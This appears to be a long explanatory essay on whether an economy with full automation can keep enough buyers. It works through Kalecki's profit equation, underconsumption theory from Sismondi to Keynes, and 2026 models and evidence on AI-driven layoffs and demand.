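# Can an automated economy persist without mass consumer demand?

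## How an economy finds buyers for what it produces

A business that cannot sell what it makes soon stops making it, and the same is true of a whole economy. Aggregate demand is all the spending on a country's newly produced final goods and services. In rich countries, most of that spending comes from ordinary households, which pay mostly out of wages. Their spending is mass consumer demand, and it depends on purchasing power, meaning the income or wealth to pay for what they want.

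Automation could break that arrangement. In the limiting case, known as full automation, machines could do all productive work more cheaply than people. Most people would then earn little or nothing from work, and would buy little unless they got money some other way. Production might shrink for lack of customers, or other buyers might replace them, such as firms building more machines, the machines' owners, governments, foreigners, or perhaps AI systems trading with one another.

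### From Reuther to Reich

The worry is older than AI, and people usually tell it as a story about cars. In the writer Rutger Bregman's 2013 version in the Washington Post, Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around a highly automated factory in the 1960s. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars.

Most of the story's details look wrong. *Quote in the News* (O'Toole, 2014) reports what the website Quote Investigator found. Reuther did claim to have had such an exchange, but in the early 1950s and with someone he described only as "a company official" or "one of the management people". The earliest evidence comes from a conference on automation that his union, the United Automobile Workers, held in November 1954. The union printed a report to that conference, *Automation* (UAW-CIO, 1955), with an introduction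 by Reuther. By March 1956, Time magazine was calling the story a legend. In Time's version, a Ford executive at the Cleveland engine plant remarks that "not one of these machines pays dues to the U.A.W." The exchange therefore seems to rest on Reuther's own account, and Henry Ford II seems to have been added later.

In 1955 Reuther took the argument to Congress. According to Time's *Automation*, he described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117, and warned of mass unemployment. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report, which he addressed, was already considering customers as well as jobs. Its *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) lists five aims of the inquiry, including learning how automation might shift "the distribution of mass purchasing power".

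The mass unemployment forecast in the 1950s did not arrive. Robinson (1965) reported in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a Detroit Free Press article, that US unemployment was below 5% and that manufacturing had added more than a million production workers in three years. A companion article by Tom Kleene reported that General Motors had about 500,000 employees in 1964, only 4,000 fewer than in the record year of 1955. Chrysler had shrunk from 165,000 to 104,000, which Kleene attributed mostly to earlier overstaffing. These figures are fair evidence against the forecasts, but they are no evidence on Reuther's question, because the workers kept their wages and went on buying cars.

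Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, raised the question again in July 2026 in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (Reich, 2026). He expects AI to destroy millions of jobs and asks where demand for AI products will come from once most people cannot afford them. He thinks shorter working weeks would not help, because employers will pay only three days' wages for a three-day week. He would instead redistribute the gains through wealth taxes that finance care services, a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays everyone a dividend, or a basic income. He ends by appealing to the self-interest of AI companies' leaders, who he says will need "a consuming public with enough income and wealth" to buy what AI can deliver.

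AI companies sell a great deal to other businesses, which use AI to make something else. This is derived demand, meaning it exists because somebody wants the thing AI helps to make. The chain of sales has to end with a final buyer, and national accounts sort final buyers into four groups.

### Four kinds of spending

Consumption is household spending on goods and services. Investment is spending on machines, buildings, software and other means of further production, plus any additions to firms' stocks of goods. Government purchases are the goods and services that public bodies pay for, from school buildings to the work of soldiers. Pensions and benefits do not count as government purchases, since they buy nothing until the recipient spends them, at which point they show up as consumption. Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports come off because consumption, investment and government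 purchases all include some foreign goods, which no domestic firm made. Altogether:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

The everyday meaning of "investment" is misleading here because it includes buying existing assets. Reich begins with about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026, including takeovers. A takeover transfers existing shares to a new owner, so it adds to aggregate demand only if someone spends the proceeds on something newly made. A new data centre adds its whole cost, minus any part that is imported.

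Total spending in this sense always equals total income. When a household pays 30,000 for a domestically made car, the whole price becomes somebody's income: wages at the car plant and the steelworks, profit, interest and rent along the way, and tax for the state. Notes on the Crises' *Where do profits come from?* gives the underlying accounting rule that "for every seller there must be a buyer".

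Income equals spending at any level of output, so this accounting identity does not establish that an economy can always buy everything it is able to produce. That claim is roughly Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand. Suppose a firm makes 100 cars and sells 80. Statisticians record the 20 unsold cars as investment in inventories, so spending and income both equal the value of 100 cars. The next month the firm makes 80 cars and sends some workers home. Spending and income both fall to the value of 80 cars, and a fifth of the plant stands idle. Something other than the identity must therefore determine the level of output.

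### Kalecki's profit equation

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki offered an account of what fixes it. (Jerome Levy had reached an equivalent equation in the United States in 1914.) Levy (2001), in *Profits*, sets out Kalecki's simplest version, which leaves out government and foreign trade and assumes that workers spend all their wages. There are then two kinds of income, wages and profits, and three kinds of spending:

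wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

Workers' consumption equals wages, so the two cancel:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

When workers spend exactly what they earn, firms as a whole get back in sales what they paid in wages. These workers therefore add nothing to firms' combined profit, though their spending supports the volume of production.

The full version takes a few more lines. Let wages and profits now be net of tax, with state benefits included in workers' income, and let taxes mean taxes minus those benefits. Income is wages + profits + taxes. Spending is workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports. Workers' consumption is wages minus whatever workers save. Setting income equal to spending and cancelling gives:

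profits = owners' consumption + investment + government deficit + export surplus − workers' saving

The government deficit is government purchases minus taxes. Workers' saving has a minus sign because firms paid that money out and did not get it back.

So far this is true by definition. Kalecki turned it into a theory by arguing that owners' spending determines their profits, because owners can decide to spend more but cannot simply decide to earn more. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, Kalecki (1968) argued that once the split of income between wages and profits is given, investment and owners' consumption determine both profits and national income, provided unsold goods do not pile up. If owners spend more, firms sell and produce more until profits have risen by as much as owners' spending.

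Owners' consumption depends partly on profits, and heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* allows for this. If owners consume a fixed amount A plus a fraction q of their profits (their propensity to consume), then profits = (A + investment)/(1 − q). With A at 7, q at 0.2 and investment at 25, profits are 32/0.8, or 40, and owners consume 15. An extra 8 of investment would raise profits by 10.

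The weak point in this argument is that investment depends on expected profits as well as creating profits. Kalecki's answer, according to *Kalecki's profit equation after 80 years*, was that current investment follows from past investment decisions. That is reasonable for a year or two, but much less safe over the decades in which an economy might automate.

Each term in the equation points to a possible substitute for workers' spending. Owners could consume more, firms could invest more, or governments could run larger deficits. A country could sell more abroad than it buys, but not all countries can do this at once, since one country's surplus is another's deficit. Workers could save less or borrow until their savings and credit run out. Taxing owners to pay for public purchases or benefits also creates buyers, but the equation does not show this effect, because the deficit stays at zero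 and after-tax profits need not change even though output rises.

Such substitutions have happened. Economist Writing Every Day's *The Kalecki Profit Equation* (2021) describes how US investment fell steeply in the financial crisis of 2008–09 while the government deficit grew sharply, and how corporate profits later reached new highs even though household incomes had suffered. The accounts show that profits and household incomes can move in different directions, though they cannot prove on their own that the deficit caused the recovery in profits.

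### The missing 55

In a simple example, an economy with no government or foreign trade can produce 100. Workers earn 60 in wages and spend all of it. Owners receive the other 40 as profit, of which they consume 15 and invest 25. Total spending is 60 + 15 + 25 = 100, so the economy sells everything it can produce.

Now suppose automation cuts the labour share, the part of total income that pays for human work, from 60% to 5%, while owners go on spending 40. At an output of 100, wages would be 5 and total spending 45, so firms cut production to 45. Wages then fall to 5% of 45, or 2.25, which reduces spending to 42.25. Each further fall is much smaller, and output settles where it equals the owners' 40 plus 5% of output, which is 40/0.95, or about 42.

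To get back to 100, someone other than wage earners has to spend 95, because wages supply only 5. Owners now spend 40, so the shortfall is 55, equal to the fall in wages from 60 to 5.

| | Before automation | After, other spending unchanged | After, gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 60 | 2.1 | 5 |
| All other spending | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| Profits before tax | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| Output | 100 | 42.1 | 100 |

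Owners could buy some of the 55 themselves as their incomes rose. Under the spending rule used above, owners who received profits of 95 would consume 26, or 11 more than before. Investment would then have to rise from 25 to 69 to supply the other 44. The example makes the problem look easier by holding capacity at 100, when automation on this scale would presumably raise it. If the economy could produce 200, wages would cover 10 and other buyers would have to purchase the remaining 190.

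In other ways the example is too harsh. It keeps prices and interest rates fixed, but both might fall and draw in more spending. Owners' spending, which the example holds at 40, could rise as new uses for machines appear, or fall if owners stop investing when more than half of existing capacity has no customers.

The loss falls on the industries that make consumer goods for workers. Kalecki divided the economy into three departments, which make investment goods, consumer goods for owners, and consumer goods for workers. In the example, these produce 25, 15 and 60 before automation. Afterwards, the first two produce the same amounts because owners' spending has not changed, but the third produces only about 2. If the labour share is the same in every department, profits in the third fall from 24 to 2, and combined profits in the other two rise from 16 to 38.

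### Three separate questions

Reich moves between three questions that need different answers. One is whether an economy can last without mass consumer demand, with other buyers taking what it is able to produce year after year. Nothing in the accounting rules this out, as the last column of the table shows. Whether anyone would want to spend that much, and on what, depends on behaviour, which an accounting identity cannot predict. In the middle column, output is 42 in an economy that could produce 100, which is a very poor result, but in the example output stays at that level. The claim that production would stop altogether therefore needs a further reason why owners' spending would collapse as well.

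Whether the transition brings a slump depends on timing. Wages could fall within a few years while new data centres, public programmes or export markets take a decade to build up, and several recent models of AI-driven slumps rely on such gaps. Whether the economy can last is a separate question. It might go through a deep depression and later run at full capacity by selling to other buyers, or it might avoid a crash but stay well below what it could produce.

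Reich closes by appealing to owners, arguing that they too have reason to care about mass purchasing power. The example supports this less than one might expect. Total profits are 40 both before and after automation, although workers' spending falls by more than nine tenths. Owners would earn 95 if other buyers filled the gap, but those buyers need not be the general public. The owners who clearly lose are those whose firms sell to workers. The car company Reuther was talking to would have been in the third department, which sells to workers, while a maker of machine tools, in the first, would have seen its profits rise.

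## The underconsumption argument from Sismondi to Keynes

If owners' spending can keep profits up while workers' spending collapses, anyone who thinks production would stop has to explain why owners would spend less too. The oldest explanation is the theory of underconsumption, which holds that production exceeds what consumers can buy, causing a slump or stagnation. Economists argued over it from the slump after the Napoleonic Wars until the Great Depression, when the British economist John Maynard Keynes changed its central claim in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936).

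In its general form the argument has four steps:

1. Firms pay workers less than the value of what they produce, so workers cannot buy all of it.
2. The rest of the income goes to owners, who consume some of it and save a large part.
3. Saving pays for new machines and buildings, so the economy can produce more.
4. Consumption does not rise enough to absorb the extra output, so goods go unsold and firms cut back.

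Step 1 proves little by itself, because somebody else receives whatever workers do not. Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman better known for his work on population, thought landlords could prevent step 2 by spending more. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say and his English ally David Ricardo disputed step 4. Keynes disputed step 3, because saving money and buying a machine are separate decisions, often made by different people.

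### Machines and missing customers

In *Political Economy* (1815), J.C.L. Simonde de Sismondi held that machinery was beneficial while markets could still grow. The stocking frame let one man do the work of a hundred, and stockings, once a luxury, then reached the poor and sold in new countries. He thought that kind of expansion would run out. Once "the whole civilized world is but one market", a country could sell more only if another sold less, and further labour-saving inventions would only displace workers.

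Sismondi's example starts with 100,000 women who each knit 100 pairs of stockings a year. At 5 shillings a pair, the ten million pairs sell for £2.5 million. Raw material costs a fifth of that, which leaves £2 million, or £20 for each knitter. Knitting frames then allow 1,000 workers to make the same number at 4s. 6d. a pair. Customers could save £250,000, enough to support 12,500 of the dismissed knitters if the customers spent it all on other people's labour. But Sismondi expects customers to go on paying 5 shillings for slightly finer stockings. That employs another 100 stocking makers, and 100 more people build and repair the frames, so 1,200 workers now live on the sum that once supported 100,000.

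This account leaves out most of the money. At £20 each, 1,200 workers receive £24,000. Customers still pay £2.5 million, so if materials cost the same as before, nearly £2 million now goes to mill owners, their lenders and the suppliers of machinery. Total demand falls only if these people spend less than the knitters did. Sismondi believed they would, because although the big manufacturer who replaces hundreds of small ones may be richer than all of them combined, "all together were, however, better consumers than he". His whole argument depends on this claim, but he gives no figures for it.

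Falling wages make things worse in his account. Labourers need work more urgently than merchants need to employ their money, so when jobs are scarce, labourers accept lower and lower wages, down to bare subsistence. Those who keep their jobs then buy less as well. Sismondi blamed the way society shares out the gains. *Functional socialism* quotes a passage from his later *New Principles* in which he imagines a worker who is "his own master" and whose machine does twelve hours' work in two. This worker would stop after two hours unless he had a use for more goods.

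J. R. McCulloch, a follower of Ricardo, was more optimistic about displaced workers. According to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019), he argued in 1821 that machines lower prices, which raises demand, and that the resulting growth in production re-employs the workers. Sismondi's stocking example already countered this argument, since the price falls by a tenth while the number of workers falls by 99 in 100. How many people return to work depends on how far prices fall and how much more customers then buy, which varies by industry.

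English history gives each of them some support. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that wages, consumption and public health were appalling in innovative places such as Manchester in the 1830s, and that prosperity became more widely shared after about 1850. Sismondi was right about several decades but wrong about the longer run. However, workers shared in the later prosperity by earning wages, which they could not do under full automation.

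Ricardo had long thought labour-saving machinery "a general good", apart from the inconvenience of moving capital and labour between trades. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* to say that he had changed his mind about its effect on workers. In a letter that year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machinery could do all of labour's work, "there would be no demand for labor". But he still denied that goods in general could go unsold. If he was right on both points, workers in a fully automated economy would have no income and the owners of the machines would buy everything.

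### Can everything be in surplus at once?

After 1815, there seemed to be clear evidence of a general glut, meaning unsold goods in nearly every industry at once. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg reports that English merchants sold goods in Italy, Germany, Russia and Brazil at losses of 25 to 33 per cent. But she also names causes unrelated to low wages, including Napoleon's blockade and a continent exhausted by war, so the episode does little to show that low wages cause gluts.

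Sismondi blamed economists for telling producers that output always finds consumers, when consumption is "in fact limited by income". He illustrates this with an isolated farmer, in a passage Luxemburg quotes. The farmer harvests 100 sacks of corn. His family eats 30, hired workers eat another 30 while they clear new land, and he sows the remaining 40, twice as much as the year before. The next harvest is 200 sacks, but there are still only enough people to eat 60. Nothing goes to waste in the first year because the corn that isn't eaten is used as seed. Corn goes to waste in the second year only if the farmer cannot find enough new people to feed or new land to sow.

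Say replied that people produce in order to buy. Sellers are anxious to get rid of the money they receive, because "the value of money is also perishable", and they can do so only by buying something. Too much cotton therefore means too little of some other product. Ricardo made the same point: "Productions are always bought by productions or by services." James Mill, another member of the school, stated the assumption about motives in *Elements of Political Economy* (1821): "No man produces for the sake of producing". On this view, producers can make too much of some goods but not of all goods at once.

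Malthus argued that if the cotton trade had too much capital, some other trade should have had too little and been earning high profits, but he could not find one. In a passage that Luxemburg reproduces, Sismondi sarcastically has his opponents answer complaints of overstocked warehouses by saying that only half are full, so "let us fill the other half, too".

The weak point in Say's law is the claim that sellers promptly spend what they receive. John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, later conceded that in a crisis people prefer holding money to buying any commodity, so all goods can be in surplus at once for a while. He blamed a temporary loss of commercial confidence. In 1892 the writer John M. Robertson made a more lasting objection, that people also want claims on future wealth, and present goods cannot satisfy that desire. This seems true of many wealthy people today.

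The classical economists also argued that saving is a form of spending, because savers hire workers. Sismondi himself accepted this point, writing that when a rich man adds to his capital, he passes that part of the product to the poor as income. The argument relied on the wages-fund theory, which held that employers pay wages from capital set aside in advance, so more saving means more pay. Keynes notes that John Stuart Mill's refutation of Malthus depended on this theory, and that Mill's successors dropped the theory but kept the conclusion. Automation weakens the conclusion further, since the saver may buy a machine instead of hiring anyone, although buying a machine is also spending.

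### Landlords as a remedy

Malthus thought people could save too much. In a letter of 1821, which Keynes quotes, he told Ricardo that there were "vast powers of production which are not put into action" because the way output was distributed gave too little motive to keep producing. Elsewhere he asked what would happen to the demand for commodities if everyone lived on bread and water for six months. He agreed with Adam Smith that saving builds up capital, but argued that some intermediate level of saving must be best for growth, though economists might never be able to identify it.

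Malthus's remedy was more spending by people who buy goods but make none for sale, such as landlords' servants. He gave part of a chapter of *Principles of Political Economy* to these "Unproductive Consumers" as a means of raising the value of a country's output. In another letter to Ricardo, he suggested that more unproductive consumption by landlords and capitalists might sometimes be "the proper remedy" when the motives to produce fail.

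The remedy works as accounting, but the rich would have to consume far more than they usually do. In the earlier example, with wages down to 5 and investment still at 25, owners would have to consume 70 to keep the economy at full output, when they would usually consume only 26.

Malthus's proposal also undercuts the argument that owners need a prosperous public. He accepted nearly everything in the underconsumption theory and concluded that the rich should live more lavishly. The theory requires only that someone consume, so Reich's appeal to owners' self-interest also needs Sismondi's claim that the rich, as consumers, are poor substitutes for ordinary households.

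Ricardo was not persuaded, and other economists followed him. Keynes thought Malthus lost the argument because he could point to depressed trade but could not explain clearly how demand became deficient.

### Saving too much

The underconsumption argument returned in 1889 with *The Physiology of Industry*. A. F. Mummery, a businessman and mountaineer, had persuaded J. A. Hobson, then a schoolteacher in Exeter, of the argument, and they wrote the book together. By Hobson's account, which Keynes reprints, an economics professor considered the book about as rational as an attempt to prove the earth flat, and the London Extension Board refused to let Hobson teach political economy.

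They reasoned that capital exists to help produce things people consume, so the amount an economy can use depends on how much people consume. Saving adds to capital while reducing consumption, so past a certain point it creates more machines than the economy can use. They concluded that in modern industrial communities "consumption limits production and not production consumption".

Hobson and Mummery expected critics to reply that falling interest and profits would discourage saving. They answered that lower profits could reduce saving in only two ways, by making people spend more or by making them produce less. People whose incomes are falling are unlikely to spend more, and a fall in production is the depression Hobson and Mummery were trying to explain. This is a good answer to the claim that markets correct oversaving painlessly, but it leaves out how cheaper borrowing might help firms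 that want to invest.

Hobson applied the theory to empire. In *Imperialism* (1902), he argued that owners who cannot sell their surplus goods or profitably invest their savings at home press governments to open markets and investment outlets abroad. He thought higher incomes for ordinary people at home would remove this pressure. His account adds a foreign buyer at step 4, but Sismondi had already seen that this solution is limited when the whole world is a single market.

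### What Keynes changed

Keynes admired Hobson but thought he had gone wrong at step 3, where Hobson supposed that excessive saving turns into excessive capital. Keynes argued that this happens only when firms misjudge the future. In his view, the main damage comes when people, at full employment, want to save more than firms want to invest. The extra saving then never becomes capital, and employment falls.

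In the same example economy before automation, owners want to save 25 at full output, and everything sells because firms invest 25. If firms want to invest only 17, sales drop by 8, incomes drop with them, people consume less, and output keeps falling until it has gone from 100 to 75. At that level workers earn and spend 45, while owners earn 30, consume 13 and save 17, which equals what firms invest. Owners save 8 less than they wanted to at full output because their income has fallen.

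Keynes argued that output can settle below capacity and stay there, because at that level firms have no reason to expand. He thought this explained "poverty in the midst of plenty", and that the danger grew with wealth. A poor community consumes nearly everything it makes, so it needs only a little investment to maintain full employment, while a rich one has to find much larger opportunities for investment. The rich community also has more capital already, which makes further investment less attractive unless interest rates fall fast enough. Modern models of slumps are largely about when interest rates fail to do this.

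Keynes sometimes claimed more than this reasoning supports. In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, he describes "a chronic tendency throughout human history" for the desire to save to be stronger than the inducement to invest. If that tendency always prevailed, it would be hard to explain why rich, unequal countries have had long periods of nearly full employment.

They are also hard to reconcile with the original four steps, which fail as a proof that unequal economies must collapse, because investment or owners' consumption can fill the gap that low wages leave. The argument still supports the conditional claim that production falls if investment is less than what people want to save at full output and no other buyer makes up the difference. A smaller labour share makes such a shortfall more dangerous, because more of total spending then depends on the decisions of owners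 and firms.

Firms presumably invest because they expect to sell something later. Hobson and Mummery argued that every addition to capital needs a matching rise in consumption in the near future, and Keynes credited them with seeing that capital arises in response to "actual and prospective consumption". If they were right, investment cannot replace consumers indefinitely, although those consumers could be Malthus's landlords instead of the general public. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky held that investment could replace consumers indefinitely, and Luxemburg attacked him for it.

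## Why competing firms may automate away their own customers

Even if every owner accepted Hobson and Mummery's point that production needs consumers, each firm might still lay off its workers, because they are only a tiny part of its market. A car company that replaces 1,000 people saves all their wages, while most of the spending they give up would have gone to supermarkets, landlords and other car companies. These lost sales are a demand externality, a cost of automation that the automating firm does not bear.

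*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this idea to examine why firms would keep automating even when they can all foresee the loss of customers. One of its examples is the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

### One firm's decision

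The model has N identical firms in one sector, each with the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c and costs one person a job. People who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay through new work or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

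ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα, where k measures how hard integration is.

The firms split total sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/N in revenue. It goes on automating until the saving just covers that loss plus the integration cost, or s = ℓ/N + kα. Each firm therefore chooses

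α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Firms that wanted to maximise their joint profit would count the whole loss ℓ, and would choose

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Neither share can go below 0 or above 1. Between those limits, firms automate too much by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI cost of 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. With a wage of 1, k = 1 and ten firms, each automated task saves 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales, of which the automating firm loses 0.035. Firms automate 66.5% of tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. The table gives one firm's profit per task, compared with its profit if nobody automated.

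| | Other nine firms automate 35% | Other nine firms automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

Whatever the others do, each firm earns about 0.05 more per task by automating 66.5% of its tasks than by automating 35%. All ten firms have this incentive, so each automates 66.5% and earns 0.012 per task, when each would have earned 0.061 if all had automated 35%. Workers lose much more. Their income, including any they recover after losing a job, falls from 1 per task to 0.755 if firms automate 35%, and to about 0.53 if they automate 66.5%.

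Each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to limit automation, and its rivals cannot easily check how much of its work it has automated. A partial agreement would help a little. If five of the ten firms maximised their combined profit, those five would automate 52.5% of their work.

### More competitors and better AI

A monopolist in this model bears the whole loss of sales, so it automates only 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and automation approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. At 70%, profit is the same as before anyone automated. Free entry does not solve the problem, because each new firm reduces the share of the loss that each firm bears.

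Real monopolists would probably show less restraint than this, because their workers spend most of their wages on other industries' products, while the model counts only spending within the sector.

Falling wages do not close the gap either. They make automation less attractive, but they also leave workers with less to spend. If wages fell almost to the cost of AI, firms would stop automating, but people would earn little more than it costs to run the machines.

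Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that the gap widens when AI produces more per task than a worker does, because this lets a firm take sales from its rivals. If AI produces 20% more, and buyers other than the sector's own workers spend 1 per task, firms in the example would automate 85% of tasks. The best joint rate stays at 35%, because when every firm produces more, the price falls and their total revenue is no higher. This result concerns profits in money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices also let each dollar buy more.

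In the model, the effect of better AI also depends on whether it becomes cheaper or easier to install. Cheaper AI equally raises the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would maximize their joint profit, so the gap stays the same until firms reach full automation. Easier installation (a lower k) first widens the gap and then closes it. With k at 0.7, firms automate 95% of tasks, although 50% would maximize their joint profit. With k at 0.35 or less, full automation maximizes joint profit, so competition no longer causes excess automation.

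Owners as a group would prefer no automation only if the saving from automating a task were smaller than the sales the sector would lose. With these values of λ and η, AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage. This condition cannot hold as the cost of AI approaches zero, because the saving approaches the whole wage and workers cannot have spent more than that. Owners with cheap, easily installed AI would choose full automation even if they could coordinate perfectly. The trap is therefore mainly a problem when automation is partial or AI is only slightly cheaper than people.

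### Taxes, basic income and profits

A tax on each automated task could make firms take into account the sales that their rivals lose. In the example, the right tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.315. It cuts the saving per task from 0.7 to 0.385, and firms then automate 35% of tasks.

Whether owners gain from the tax depends on where the money goes. At 35% automation, each firm pays about 0.11 per task in tax, which is more than the 0.061 it gains from automating. If the government returns the revenue to firms, they get the full 0.061. If it spends the revenue in ways that bring the firms no sales, they end up worse off than in the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending it on displaced workers and retraining, which would raise η and so reduce the tax needed later. They also warn that a country acting alone might push automation abroad.

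In the model, a universal basic income does not reduce automation. It adds the same amount to every cell of the table, so 66.5% automation remains each firm's best choice. It might even widen the gap by raising profits and attracting more firms. A tax on profits reduces every firm's profit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best choice either.

Other measures only partly close the gap. Wage insurance and severance pay go only to people who lose their jobs, so they raise η and reduce the sales lost per task. If those people moved into better-paid work and η rose above 1, firms would automate too little. Giving workers a share of profits also narrows the gap, but no firm in the model would do so voluntarily.

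The finding on basic income is about how much firms automate, not whether they have customers. In the model, a basic income raises the spending that does not depend on the sector's wages, and under full automation all demand comes from that spending.

### The customers the model takes for granted

Total spending on the sector's products is

D = A + λwLN[1 − (1 − η)α]

where L is the number of tasks in each firm and α is now the average automation rate. A stands for spending by buyers outside the sector or out of capital income, and the model holds it fixed. If firms automate everything (α = 1) and displaced workers recover nothing (η = 0), the bracket is zero and D = A.

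The paper's introduction describes firms automating "their way to boundless productivity and zero demand". The equation gives zero demand only if A is zero, and then firms could not have made a profit before automation either. Workers spend at most what firms pay them, so any profit before automation must come from A, much as in Kalecki's equation. If workers spend half their wages in the sector, A must be at least 0.5 per task for firms to break even before automating.

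Suppose spending from buyers other than the sector's workers (A) is 1 per task, integration costs nothing and displaced workers replace none of their lost income. Before automation, firms take in 1.5 per task, pay 1 in wages and earn 0.5. After full automation, they take in 1, pay 0.3 for AI and earn 0.7. Sales fall by a third because the sector's workers no longer buy anything, but the owners earn 0.2 more per task.

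Output does not fall either. In the basic model, every task yields one unit of output whoever does it, and the price adjusts until firms have sold everything. Weak demand therefore lowers prices and profits but never leaves cars unsold or factories idle. Firms could still close if revenue no longer covered their costs, but that depends on A. The model shows that competing owners can earn less than they could by acting together, but not that the economy would stop.

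The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension, and the automation rate changes little. In the example, firms automate 66.5% of tasks if owners spend nothing in the sector, 65.7% if they spend 20% of their profits there, and 63.6% if they spend half. The best joint rate is 35% whether owners spend 20% or half. Each firm gets only a small part of what other firms' owners spend, so it still ignores most of its effect on total sales.

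Owners' spending matters more for the level of profits. With full automation, no integration costs and no replacement of lost wages, the extension implies that

profits = (A − cost of AI)/(1 − share of profits that owners spend)

This has the same form as the earlier version of Kalecki's equation in which owners consume part of their profits. If A is 1 per task, AI costs 0.3 per task and owners spend 20% of their profits, profits are 0.875 per task, compared with 0.7 if owners spend nothing. Owners' spending multiplies the profits that come from other buyers' spending, but cannot replace that spending. If A only just covered the cost of AI, there would be no profits for owners to spend.

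The model also treats the money firms spend on automation as if it disappeared. When firms in the original example automate 66.5% of tasks, they pay about 0.20 per task for AI and 0.22 for integration, or 0.42 in total, while workers lose about 0.47. This assumption is reasonable for one industry, since the money goes elsewhere. In a whole economy, the money becomes income for AI developers, chip makers, power companies and their owners, and the effect on demand depends on how they use it. The model does not explicitly include investment or any effect of interest rates on it.

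### Replies and evidence

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that one firm's payroll supports other firms' sales, but reach a different conclusion about the trap. They model a region where all service firms already use AI. A firm can keep a full team of specialists, which is a fixed cost but lets it earn more on each sale, or it can cut the team and buy more AI as orders come in. Keeping the team pays only if the local market is large enough.

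Suppose the team costs an extra 10 and lets a firm keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 50. The team then pays for itself if the firm's sales reach 100. If sales are 110 when all firms keep their teams and 90 when none do, both situations are stable because no firm gains by switching alone, but every firm earns more when all keep their teams. A temporary payment from automated firms to those with full teams could return the region to that situation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers lose income.

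Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership of firms does not necessarily help, because AI fees go to a supplier outside the region. This is plausible for a city, but no supplier is outside the world economy.

Other models rule out a shortage of demand by assumption. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), saving always equals investment and output stays at its potential, so lost wages cannot cause a recession. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) assumes flexible prices, and all output goes to consumption, replacement of capital, the costs of automation or owners abroad. Automation can still make households poorer in Bayraktar's model. Consumption falls in a deliberately harsh scenario with concentrated ownership, poor retraining and rapid obsolescence of old equipment, and it rises when productivity gains are larger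 and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data places the country near the boundary between falling and rising consumption. Whether a shortage of customers appears in any of these models depends largely on the model's assumptions about spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Finding both would be fairly good evidence for their model, but rising profits would not refute it, because profits rise slightly even in their own example. In a sector with many firms that still leave some tasks to people, profits end up below their starting level only if the saving per task is less than about twice the sales lost.

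So far, the United States shows neither sign clearly. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $206 billion in the third, and consumer spending also grew (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026) puts profits at 13.4% of GDP. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, finds little evidence that AI has reduced employment in the most exposed occupations. Employment at firms that adopted enterprise AI grew by 10% over the next two years, though growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

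AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, may be starting to change this. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses 34.8 million US job postings and estimates firms' exposure to agents from movements in their share prices. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. This is evidence that some firms are hiring less, but not that other firms are losing sales as a result.

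*Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2019) estimates how technology that replaced routine work affected demand and employment in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. Substituting machines for people reduced the demand for labour by an estimated 22 million jobs. Lower prices increased sales and added 34 million, and people spent the resulting income on local services, which added another 50 million. Because the supply of workers was limited, employment rose by much less than the demand for labour, about 20 million jobs, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 102 million.

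By those estimates, automation created more demand than it destroyed, though in a period when people could still move into other jobs. When Gregory and colleagues counted only spending from wages, the total effect on labour demand was half as large. The other half came from spending from profits and other non-wage income. The basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap* sets that spending to zero.

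## Whether falling wages would cause a lasting slump

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a fictional memo from June 2028 about an America where nothing replaces the wages that people lose to AI. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

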